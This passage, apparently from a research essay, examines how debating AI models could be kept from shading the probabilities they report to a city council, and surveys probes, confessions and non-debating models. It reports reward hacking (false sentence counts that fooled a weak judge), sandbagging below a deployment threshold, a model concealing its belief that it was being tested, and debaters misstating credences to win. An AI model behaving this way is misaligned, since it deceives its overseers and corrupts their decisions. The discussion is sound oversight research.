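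When messages are cheap talk, a pure contest may not help the judge at all. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing. They also rank collaborative debate above competitive debate, and their error-detection experiments support this ranking. But the theoretical ranking compares the best collaborative equilibrium with the worst competitive one, so it is weak evidence against contests.

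Debaters in training must also discover what the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn from verdicts alone, without seeing the right answers. In one constructed example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds however long they continue, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Wrong verdicts can also cause surprisingly many mistakes. On some problems where cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. However, cooperation here means that both debaters want to find the right answer, and anyone who could rely on that would hardly need a debate.

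### The congestion charge without credences

Suppose the city takes the advice and hears only arguments, and the council votes 5–4 for the charge. Each councillor votes for it if they think the probability of meeting the traffic target is above a personal threshold, which is 0.25 for five councillors and 0.70 for the other four. The vote would be 5–4 whether the councillors all believed the probability was 0.30 or 0.65. If the five had a threshold of 0.35 instead, a council that believed 0.30 would reject the charge unanimously. Nobody can infer the probability from the vote without knowing the thresholds.

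Heckett and Conitzer avoid this difficulty by assuming a single judge who has a preferred winner in each possible state of the world. Nine councillors with different thresholds do not share such a preference.

Reading the transcript may not help much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge penalises only errors above a set tolerance. The debater can shift each probability slightly up or down and still win. These shifts can give the judge information about an unrelated question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So even when the verdict is correct, a debater has some freedom to influence what else the judge believes. Similarly, Pro might win on clean air with entirely accurate arguments but leave councillors too optimistic about traffic.

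Defenders of the pure contest have a good answer to the voting problem: the city can keep values out by holding a separate debate on the traffic claim alone and asking the judge for a probability. But the accuracy of that probability depends on the evidence the judge hears and how the judge weighs it. After hearing two studies from each side, the council in the earlier example ended at 0.63. If it had heard all six studies but started at 0.50, it would have ended at 0.50, because the studies cancel out. Pro and Con believe 0.30 in both cases, and the council could not tell that from its own number.

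Redundancy is therefore a poor reason not to ask. If the council reaches 0.30 unaided, it loses little by hearing that the models agree. Kovařík's objection is more serious because it concerns the drawbacks of asking, but it applies only when asking changes the rewards. If the council reaches 0.63 and learns that both models' credence is 0.30, it still won't know who is right, because the models may have misread the studies or the council may not have heard enough of them. It can ask for the other two studies before it votes.

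## Asking for probabilities before sides are assigned

The city can ask the models for their credences without giving them a reason to shade if it asks before either knows which side it will argue:

1. The city lists the factual claims that the decision depends on, worded precisely enough to check later.
2. Two models, A and B, read the same evidence, and each privately states a probability for every claim. The city seals the numbers, so neither model can see the other's or revise its own.
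3. A coin toss decides which model argues for the charge.
4. The models debate and the judge gives a verdict. The city chooses whether to show the judge the sealed numbers before the verdict or after it.
5. Once the city learns whether a claim was true, it pays each model a small accuracy score for its sealed number.

### The coin-toss argument

Suppose the judge sees the numbers before the verdict. Let f(r) be the chance that the council adopts the charge when A has stated r for the traffic claim. If A and B argue equally well, A wins with chance f(r) as Pro and 1 − f(r) as Con. It doesn't yet know which it will be, so its chance of winning is

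½ × f(r) + ½ × [1 − f(r)] = ½

whatever r is. With the slope of 0.4 from the earlier example, stating 0.50 instead of 0.30 would help A by eight percentage points as Pro and hurt it by eight as Con. Only the accuracy score still depends on r, so A does best by stating its credence of 0.30, however small L is. If L were zero, A would have no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either.

This is a calculation from the reward rules, not a published theorem or an experimental finding, and several of its assumptions could easily fail.

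### Where the argument breaks down

The toss has to be unpredictable. If A expects to argue for the charge with probability q, its chance of winning is

(1 − q) + (2q − 1) × f(r)

and r matters again unless q is exactly one half. With the same slope, L = 1 and a credence of 0.30, A does best by stating 0.34 if q is 0.6 and 0.46 if q is 0.9. A model could learn to guess its side from something as trivial as the order in which the software asks the two models for their numbers. The city can test for this by checking, over many debates, whether sealed numbers lean towards the side that each model later argues. If the toss is fair and the models can't predict it, any such lean is due to chance.

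Letting debaters choose their sides is worse, because a model that expects to choose can state an extreme probability and then argue for whichever side it supports. If a stated probability of 0.50 would leave the council evenly split, A would do best by stating 0.10 and arguing against the charge. Models make this kind of choice in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), where they choose a stance to persuade a judge, sometimes after learning the judge's persona.

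The council must also treat a number the same way whichever side it comes from. Suppose each unit of stated probability raises the chance of adoption by 0.4 when it comes from Pro but by only 0.2 when it comes from Con. A high number then helps A more as Pro than it hurts A as Con, and with L = 1, A does best by stating 0.35. The city can prevent this by showing the council both numbers without saying which model gave which.

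Differences in skill are harder to deal with. Suppose A is the stronger debater and its skill adds d(r) to its chance of winning on either side, so that its chance before the toss is ½ + d(r). Skill probably matters most when the judge is undecided, so let d(0.5) = 0.10 and d(0.9) = 0.02. If A's credence in the claim is 0.90, stating 0.50 instead would raise its chance of winning by 0.08 and lower its Brier score by 0.16. If a win is worth 1, A does better by stating 0.90 than 0.50 only when L is more than 0.5.

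Even then, A may do best by stating a number in between. If its advantage falls with the square of the distance from 0.50, its best answer is 0.77 when L = 1 and 0.88 when L = 10. B, the weaker debater, does better when the council has already made up its mind. If B has the same credence and its advantage rises with that squared distance at the same rate, its best answer is 1 when L = 1 and 0.92 when L = 10. The council then gets two numbers that misstate the models' credence, even though neither model has a side yet. Two copies of one model should argue about equally well, so this is mainly a problem when different models debate.

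The sealed probability can also be out of date by the end of the debate, for instance if B raises a study that A had overlooked. If A is asked again before the verdict, it knows its side and so has a motive to shade its answer. If A is asked after the verdict, its answer can no longer change who won, but it also comes too late to inform the council's vote.

### Taking two votes

The city can avoid most of these problems by taking two votes. The council first votes on the arguments alone to decide which debater wins. The city then opens the sealed probabilities and asks each model for an updated one. Finally, the council votes on whether to adopt the charge. A stated probability can't affect the first vote, so differences in skill and guesses about the toss no longer give either model a reason to misreport.

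The arrangement has drawbacks. Councillors may take the first vote less seriously because they know it doesn't bind the city. The council can't use the sealed numbers to reach its verdict, and neither debater can challenge the other's. The debaters also have to keep their numbers out of their speeches, or the council will hear slanted versions of them before it votes.

With two votes, the city could toss the coin first and ask for the probabilities afterwards, and neither model would have a reason to slant its answer. The case for asking first then depends on whether taking a side changes what a debater believes, and experiments on people suggest that it can.

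### Learning one's role before or after the evidence

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested the effect of timing in an experiment with students of public policy and law. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the experiment in detail. Each pair of students read the same file about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. They predicted how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded, then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without agreement cost them $5,000 in the experiment's currency, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

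Some students learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before opening the file, and the others learned only after they had read it and made their predictions. Students earned a bonus of one real dollar if their prediction was within $5,000 of the award, which gave them a small reason to be accurate. The researchers promised not to show the predictions to the other side, so students had no reason to bluff.

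When plaintiffs and defendants knew their roles from the start, the plaintiffs predicted larger awards than the defendants did. These pairs were also less likely to settle, and took longer when they did. Because the roles were assigned at random and participants had no motive to misreport their predictions, the roles must have changed what they believed.

The settlement result is more informative than the predictions. Students who predicted first had no role to bias them, so any gap between the predictions of future plaintiffs and future defendants was due to chance. They had roles by the time they negotiated, yet they still settled more often than students who knew their roles from the start. This suggests that an estimate formed before a role is assigned partly persists afterwards. In his lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) gives the hypothesis behind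 the design, which is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

The size of the effect is doubtful. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they learned their roles first, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis comparing the original effect with no effect gave most of its support to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because the difference was in the same direction. The direction is probably right, but a city shouldn't expect a large benefit from timing alone.

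*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. In the replication, people's tendency to give more weight to arguments for their own side accounted for the whole effect that knowing their role had on settlement. If models behave similarly, the city should keep the side out of the prompt both when A and B read the evidence and when they state their probabilities.

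Higher pay for accuracy may not correct a bias of this kind. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites an experiment by Engel and Glöckner that offered students €100 for accurately predicting a court's ruling. The offer did not reduce the bias. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, but their role may already have distorted that belief.

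### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

If a debater already knows its side, the city could try a remedy that has worked on people. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave the motorcycle case to 98 MBA students who all knew their roles before reading it. Half then had to list the weaknesses of their own case before predicting the award.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
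|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

The instructions may have contributed to the result. They warned plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, a hint about which way each side should adjust. Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive and tried a similar exercise on 468 law students acting as the parties' lawyers. Without the list, plaintiffs' lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than defendants' lawyers did, a difference of only borderline significance that disappeared with the list.

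But the students' views of a fair settlement barely changed. Plaintiffs' lawyers put it about $16,000 higher than defendants' lawyers did, with or without the list. This is reasonably good news for the city, because it wants factual estimates from the models and can leave judgements of fairness to the councillors. The remedy may also work less well when the stakes are real. Stark and Milyavsky report that a study of practising lawyers working on actual cases did not reproduce the benefit.

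These exercises corrected sincere mistakes but gave nobody a new reason to be honest, so they wouldn't stop deliberate shading. Pro could list the charge's weaknesses well and still state 0.50 if that number helped it win. Listing weaknesses therefore makes most sense for the updated numbers that the city collects after the first vote, when neither model can gain by shading but each has spent the debate arguing for its side.

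### Asking a trained debater a neutral question

Sealing a debater's probabilities before the toss that assigns sides keeps its side from influencing them, but the model has still been trained to win debates. The same weights produce its probabilities and its speeches, so the city can't be sure that the model will report its credence when asked a factual question.

People find it hard to set aside an advocate's role when asked to. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students in a mock Supreme Court argument to be counsel for the petitioner, counsel for the respondent or a justice, then asked them who would win. More than half of the petitioner's counsel predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of the respondent's counsel. The justices fell in between.

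In most classes the students had learned their roles at most about 40 minutes earlier. In the last two semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that they had been advocates and that he now wanted their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. He also notes that the bias in Engel and Glöckner's work persisted after people had given up their roles. Numbers that the city collects after the first vote may therefore be biased even though the contest is over.

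Unlike a law student, a model can be restarted as a fresh copy that has never seen an assigned side, but the copy keeps whatever habits it learned in training. If the model argued for and against each kind of claim equally often, rewarding it for winning shouldn't have pushed its beliefs consistently towards yes or no. It could still have learned to sound certain about everything, because confident debaters win. It might then state 0.95 for a claim it would otherwise put at 0.80, whichever side it went on to argue. If it also learned to shade its probabilities when it knew which side it was on, it might carry that habit over to questions asked before sides are assigned.

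Training on the sealed numbers should counteract these habits, though the verdict makes the training signal noisy. A win or a loss changes a model's reward by 1, while stating 0.50 instead of 0.30 lowers the reward by only 0.04 on average when L = 1. The verdict's effect averages out over enough tosses, but that could take thousands of debates. A trainer can avoid most of this noise by using only the accuracy score to adjust how the model states its sealed numbers, and using the verdict only to improve its arguments.

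The city would still need to check that the sealed probabilities are reliable. It could test the model's calibration before and after debate training, using claims whose answers the testers know but which weren't in the model's training data or prompt. It could also ask some fresh copies how likely traffic is to fall by at least 15% and others how likely it is not to. The two answers should add up to about 1. If they total 1.3, the model is overestimating the probability of whichever claim it is asked about, and its sealed numbers aren't reliable credences.

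### Incentives once the numbers are sealed

With a fair toss and two votes, neither model has a reason to misreport its probability for a claim that the city can check whatever it decides. If each model earns its own Brier score, their total reward still varies, but this does much less damage than in an open debate. Both probabilities are fixed before the first argument, so nothing A or B says can change either score, and the debate itself is still zero-sum. A debater can therefore raise a damaging but uncertain point about bus capacity without risking an accuracy penalty.

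The city can also make the total constant by giving each model its own Brier score minus the other's. Earlier, this rule led Con to hide a study so that Pro wouldn't correct its probability. Here Pro's probability is already sealed, so Con gains nothing by hiding the study, and citing it may win the verdict. But if the city scored the updated probabilities the same way, Con would again do better by hiding the study.

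Claims remain a problem if the city can check them only by adopting the charge, because a model that earns its own Brier score on adoption and nothing on rejection still has an incentive to push for adoption. Suppose the binding vote has the slope of 0.4 and would be evenly split at a stated probability of 0.50. A model with a credence of 0.30 would do best by stating about 0.57. Shrinking L doesn't help, because it reduces the gain from adoption and the penalty for inaccuracy by the same proportion.

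Rewarding each model with its score minus the other's helps, at least when both have the same credence. If B honestly states 0.30, A's expected reward is zero if it also states 0.30 and negative if it states anything else, so A has no reason to steer the vote.

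## Asking a model that does not debate, or reading a model's internal activity

Even a sealed probability comes from a model trained to win arguments. The city could instead ask a model that takes no part in the debate, or try to read a debater's belief from its internal activity.

Courts have good reason to want a witness whom neither side has hired. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two widely used measures of risk. They misled some experts into thinking the prosecution had hired them, and others into thinking the defence had. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores than the defence group, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution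 expert would rate an offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Opposing experts had already disagreed in this way in real cases, but lawyers might have been hiring experts who already leaned their way. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains that the experiment rules this out because it assigned experts to sides at random. Follow-up surveys suggested that experts knew about the bias in general but often overlooked their own vulnerability to it, so a court can't expect hired experts to correct it themselves. An expert whom neither side hired is expensive for a court, but a city that uses AI models may pay no more than the cost of running another copy.

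### Choosing a non-debating model

A non-debating model gets no reward from the verdict, so V is zero in the earlier shading formula. It therefore does best by stating its credence, however small its accuracy score is and however much its answer sways the council. A debater asked before the toss has the same incentive only if the toss is unpredictable and the two models argue equally well.

If the city can score a model's accuracy only after adopting the charge, even a model that does not debate has a stake in the decision. The city can avoid this by scoring the model only on claims it is not helping to decide, such as earlier traffic forecasts. The model's answer about the charge then has no effect on its score, but the city has to trust that the honest habits it learned on scored claims will carry over.

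The most convenient choice is a copy of the debater that the developer saved before debate training began. It has the debater's general knowledge but hasn't learned to sound certain in order to win. It may not have learned some useful things that debate training taught, such as which kinds of traffic study have flaws an opponent can expose. It also shares any mistakes from the earlier training. If their shared training text exaggerates the success of congestion charges, Pro, Con and the copy will all give the traffic claim too high a probability, and the council will mistake their agreement for confirmation.

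Asking more copies barely helps with this. Suppose the error in each copy's number has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of n copies then has an error with variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If σ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.8, averaging the answers of ten copies reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.091, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.089. Now suppose the city asks one copy and one differently trained model, which is less accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.12, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the copy's. The average of their two answers has a standard deviation of 0.089, about as good as an unlimited number of copies. These figures are invented, but adding a less accurate, differently trained model can help more than adding copies when the copies share most of their errors.

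The differently trained model may have less information about the subject, though. In the earlier example with six traffic studies, a model that has information from all six gives a credence of 0.30, while one that has both favourable studies but only two of the four unfavourable ones gives 0.63. Both answers are equally honest. A council with both numbers can ask each model which studies it relied on, then give the less informed model the two it lacked and ask for its credence again.

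### What happens to the debate about traffic

Even a good non-debating model can damage the debate. Suppose the council would believe a probability of a from the arguments alone, the non-debating model states m, and the council settles on

(1 − k) × a + k × m

where k is the weight it gives to the model. Con has found a study that would lower a by 0.10, and its chance of winning rises by 0.4 for each unit that the council's belief falls. Citing the study therefore raises that chance by 0.04 × (1 − k). This comes to four percentage points if the council ignores the model, one point if k is 0.75, and nothing if the council simply adopts the model's number. In that case Con would do better to spend its turns on air quality or shopkeepers. The verdict rewards still add up to the same total, but neither debater gains by exposing the other's errors about traffic.

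The council loses most when the non-debating model is wrong. If the model gives 0.60 because it missed the study, Con could correct the estimate but has no incentive to.

The city could let the non-debating model read the debate before it answers. Con would then have a good reason to cite the study, because doing so might lower the model's credence from 0.60 to 0.30, but Pro would have an equally good reason to mislead the model. The model would still report its belief honestly, but both debaters would have worked to distort that belief, and the model would in effect be a second judge. A copy of the debater knows most of what the debater knows, so it should at least be harder to fool than the weaker models that mostly gained so little as judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

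Taking two votes, as in the design with sealed numbers, works better. After the first vote settles the debaters' rewards, the city opens two numbers from the non-debating model, one given before the debate and one given after it read the transcript. Neither number can change who won, so Con still gains just as much by citing the study, and no debater gains by aiming its arguments at the model. If the model's number moved from 0.60 to 0.30, councillors can see how much the debate changed the estimate of a model that had no side to argue, and they can ask which argument caused the change.

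Under this arrangement, nobody asks the debaters for probabilities. Pro may still state a probability that favors its side, but the council doesn't have to rely on it. The debaters' rewards remain zero-sum, so each still gains by exposing the other's errors. These conclusions follow from the reward rules, but experiments would be needed to show whether councillors can judge the arguments without looking ahead to the model's number.

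### A separately rewarded report from the debater

Asking a non-debating model gives the city that model's view of traffic, but doesn't show what Pro believed when it told the council 0.45. The city has to ask Pro for that, and can try to get an honest answer by rewarding the answer separately from the debate.

OpenAI has tested a similar idea outside debate. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce reports it calls "confessions". After the model answers a request, a further message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model scores this report only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheats and then admits to cheating keeps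 the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission.

OpenAI then gave the model tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as exploiting loopholes or making things up. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved half the time, for example, it would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

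A second experiment shows why separate rewards might work even with a poor judge. The researchers asked for texts whose sentences had exact lengths, such as a letter alternating between 12 and 18 words. A weak model that was bad at counting judged both the texts and the confessions. The trained model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. Over the same training, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure.

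Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happened because admitting a fault is usually easier than hiding it. They imagine a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it gets more reward on average by trying to trick them. Even if the model could also trick the judge of its confession half the time, it would do better to confess honestly if an honest confession would convince the judge more often than that. An honest confession probably would, because a model that cheated can show exactly how. The judge then has to check only the admitted fault, which is much easier than searching the whole answer for hidden ones.

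A credence is harder to check than a word count. If Pro believed 0.30 but told the council 0.45, and afterwards insists that it believed 0.45, the judge can't tell from the number that Pro is lying. An honest report of 0.30 would look no more convincing, so being judged on honesty gives Pro no reason to report 0.30. The judge could check the confession if Pro's written reasoning contained an estimate of 0.30 followed by a decision to say 0.45, but Pro might not write its estimate down.

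For a checkable claim, the city can replace the judge with the Brier score. Pro then expects a score of 0.79 for reporting 0.30 and about 0.77 for repeating 0.45. The difference is small, but Pro has no competing incentive as long as the city collects the report after the first vote and uses the accuracy score to train only the report. The debate stays zero-sum, and Pro and Con still have the same motive to expose each other's errors.

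Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to meet an objective, and less likely to say that it was unsure. But the results seemed to get worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

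A debater might likewise admit that the evidence supported a credence of only 0.30 without admitting that it had raised the number to win. That would probably be acceptable, because the council needs the 0.30 more than it needs an explanation. But the council would have to ask about every factual claim it cares about. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly when asked but not volunteer information that nobody thought to ask for.

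The choice between a confession and a fresh copy depends partly on what the council wants to know. A model that confesses has access to the internal activity behind its original answer, while a fresh copy sees only the transcript. That access could help the model report accurately, though Barak and colleagues have not yet measured by how much. But the debater has also just argued for one side, which may bias its report. Spamann's law students stayed biased even when he asked for their neutral opinion. If Pro honestly reports 0.40 after the debate and a fresh copy states 0.30, Pro may have learned something from the debate, or arguing for its side may have biased its estimate upward.

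### How researchers train a probe

Confessions and non-debating models both rely on what a model reports. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property directly from a model's internal activity.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary AI that has three neurons. A researcher records their activity while the AI processes various texts about cats, then averages the results and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, and activity in this direction suggests that the AI is processing something about cats. Real models have far more neurons, but the geometry is the same. To build a probe for truth, researchers look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

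Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes like this on Google's Gemma 3 models:

1. They had a language model write yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then had it rewrite each question so that the opposite answer was correct, which prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising the word "yes".
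2. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the internal activity at every layer as it processed the answer.
3. They used 90% of the questions to fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here predicts whether an answer is correct from the recorded activity.
4. They tested the regression on the remaining questions, and under several different prompts, to find the layer where it worked best.

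The recorded activity is a long list of numbers, x. The regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

It then converts the score s into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50. If the council ran the probe on the statement that the charge would cut traffic by at least 15% and got −0.85, which gives a probability of 0.30, it could be tempted to take that probability as the model's credence.

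That conclusion would be premature. If the regression's weights and constant were twice as large, it would sort every training answer into the same group, but the score would be −1.7 and the probability about 0.15. The size of the weights depends on technical choices, such as how strongly researchers penalise large ones. The training questions also have settled answers, so the probe has not been trained to recognise the activity of a model that is 30% confident.

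Researchers can correct the scale by checking the probe's calibration on claims with known outcomes. If only 20% of the claims that the probe puts at 0.30 turn out to be true, researchers can relabel that reading as 0.20. This gives the council a useful forecast, but it isn't necessarily the model's credence. For instance, a model might have a credence of 0.90 in claims that are true only 70% of the time. A well-calibrated probe would give those claims 0.70, which corrects the model's overconfidence but misstates its credence.

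To recover the credence itself, researchers could train a probe to predict the beliefs that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's answers and bets in neutral settings, then apply the probe to the same model while it debates. The probe would have examples of 30% confidence to learn from, but it would also learn any errors in the inferred beliefs.

### When nobody can label the examples

A probe needs labelled examples, but nobody can label a large set of the hard-to-check claims that debate is meant for. Researchers therefore have to train the probe on easy questions and hope that it also works on hard ones.

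On easy questions, the truth, the model's belief and popular opinion usually match. For example, it's true that sound can't travel through a vacuum, the model believes it, and most educated people would agree. A probe that detects popular opinion would therefore pass the same tests as a probe that detects belief. The two would give different results only when the model knew something that most people didn't, which is when the council would most want to know what it believed.

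The city can find better labels for traffic than for most subjects. Other cities have adopted charges and measured the effect on traffic, so researchers can collect old forecasts with known outcomes. But those outcomes may be in a model's training data, and recalling that a past charge worked is different from estimating whether a new one will. Recent cases that aren't in the training data would test the probe more fairly, though there may be only a handful of them.

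In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that avoids labels altogether, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It uses the fact that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If the probe gives q₊ to "the charge will cut traffic by 15%" and q₋ to "the charge will not cut traffic by 15%", the method looks for weights that minimise

(q₊ + q₋ − 1)² + min(q₊, q₋)²

over many such pairs. The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could give 0.50 to everything, so the second term penalises it for hedging.

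That second term makes the method a poor source of credences, because it favours certainty even when the model is rightly uncertain. A pair of 0.30 and 0.70 adds up to 1 but gets a penalty of 0.09, while a pair of 0 and 1 gets none. The formula also has no term for truth. A probe that had learned Pro's position could score just as well as one that had learned the truth, because the answer Pro would give also reverses when a claim is negated.

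Lampinen and colleagues retested the method on Gemma. It usually did better than chance when no conversation came before the question. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation and sometimes failed even on unrelated facts.

Other methods that do without labels have also lost some accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons in open-weight models and used them to detect harmful text. This required no labelled examples and generally worked better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Detecting harmful text is probably easier than detecting belief, since people can check the result by reading the text.

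### Whether a probe reads the belief or the role

A probe is useful in a debate only if it still tracks the model's belief when the model argues against that belief. Early evidence was encouraging. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that gave systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' middle layers usually still identified the right answer.

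Lampinen and colleagues found that longer role-play can make a probe fail. They began with a simple test in which a user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks it to reverse its answers. After this instruction and two example questions, the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which until then had always been the true one.

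They then trained a better probe by adding opposite-day questions, labelled with the true answers, to its examples. To measure how well it worked, they subtracted its score for the wrong answer to each question from its score for the correct answer, and added up the differences. A positive total, or margin, means the probe mostly favours correct answers, and a negative one means it favours wrong answers.

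The better probe still failed in conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma process two conversations it hadn't taken part in. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a role-play, a model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout on basic science questions but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

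Their next experiment is the closest to a debate. Gemma processed a script in which two copies of a model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play and not to any deeper change in what the model knows or believes. That seems right, since a model is unlikely to change its mind about consciousness with every turn.

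If the same thing happened in the traffic debate, a probe would read high on Pro and low on Con even though both have a credence of 0.30. Because Pro and Con would be separate copies that each keep to one side, the readings would not swing, and the council could mistake them for a sincere disagreement. They would be no more useful to the council than the 0.45 and 0.20 that the debaters stated.

A model's internal activity may be easier to interpret on traffic than on consciousness. Nobody can be sure of the right answers to some questions about a model's inner life, and a model can presumably adopt a new description of itself more readily than a new view of the evidence from other cities. But the readings also reversed in the chakra conversation, which Lampinen and colleagues chose partly because its questions should have clearer answers. The experiments covered only a small number of conversations,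 so they show that such reversals can happen, but not how often.

The changes also seem to grow with model size. They were strongest in the largest Gemma model, which has 27 billion parameters, and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Debates between highly capable models could therefore be harder to read than these experiments suggest.

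The framing of the role also mattered. When a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one, the readings moved much less. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly affected them. A debater told plainly that its speeches are an exercise might therefore be easier to read than one told to be a passionate supporter of the charge. The city could test this on questions with known answers by having a model argue both sides under each set of instructions and checking whether the probe still favours the correct answer.

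Researchers could also train the probe on debates, labelling each claim as true or false regardless of which side the model is arguing. This might not be enough, since training on opposite-day questions didn't stop the readings from reversing in other conversations. A probe that worked in debates about bus fares and parking might still fail in one about the congestion charge.

### Translating internal activity into words

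A newer approach describes a model's internal activity in words instead of giving a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's activity into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label anything as true or false.

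When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A debater that privately doubts the traffic claim raises a similar problem, because it has a reason not to state its belief. But the training rewards descriptions only for allowing the other copy to reconstruct the model's activity, not directly for being faithful to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to corroborate their audit findings.

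A description is also less precise than a probability. Even a faithful one might show only that Pro doubts the charge will cut traffic enough. If Pro had stated 0.90, that would alert the council to shading, but a councillor deciding whether the probability is above 0.25 would still need a number from another source.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. As this continues, a judge who checks a debater's confession against its written reasoning will have less evidence to use. Lindsey says this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect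 internal activity directly.

### Keeping the reading out of the verdict

If the probe's reading has no effect on who wins, a debater has no reason to misreport its credence, because nobody asks it for a number and its reward doesn't depend on the reading. The verdict rewards stay zero-sum, and each debater still gains by exposing the other's errors.

All of this can change if the council sees the readings before it votes on who won. If a high reading on Pro makes councillors more likely to believe the traffic claim, the reading affects the verdict and therefore Pro's reward, even if the city never meant to reward Pro for its reading. Rewarding a model on a probe's reading can make the reading unreliable. And if the council gave the readings so much weight that the arguments about traffic no longer mattered, Con would again have no reason to cite its study.

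The city should therefore keep the readings sealed until after the first vote, as it does with the non-debating model's numbers. It should also keep the readings out of any later training of the debaters.

The readings would then be most useful alongside other estimates. Suppose a fresh copy gives a probability of 0.30, and the probe reads 0.60 on Pro and 0.15 on Con. The probe is probably detecting the debaters' roles, and the council should give more weight to the copy's estimate. If the probe reads 0.70 on the fresh copy itself, which has no side to argue, the copy may have learned in training to understate the probability of such claims, or the probe may be badly calibrated. Researchers can investigate by testing the copy and the probe on recent traffic forecasts whose outcomes the model hasn't seen, and checking whether the copy's stated probabilities or the probe's readings are closer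 to what happened.

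## Scoring debaters on claims that can later be checked

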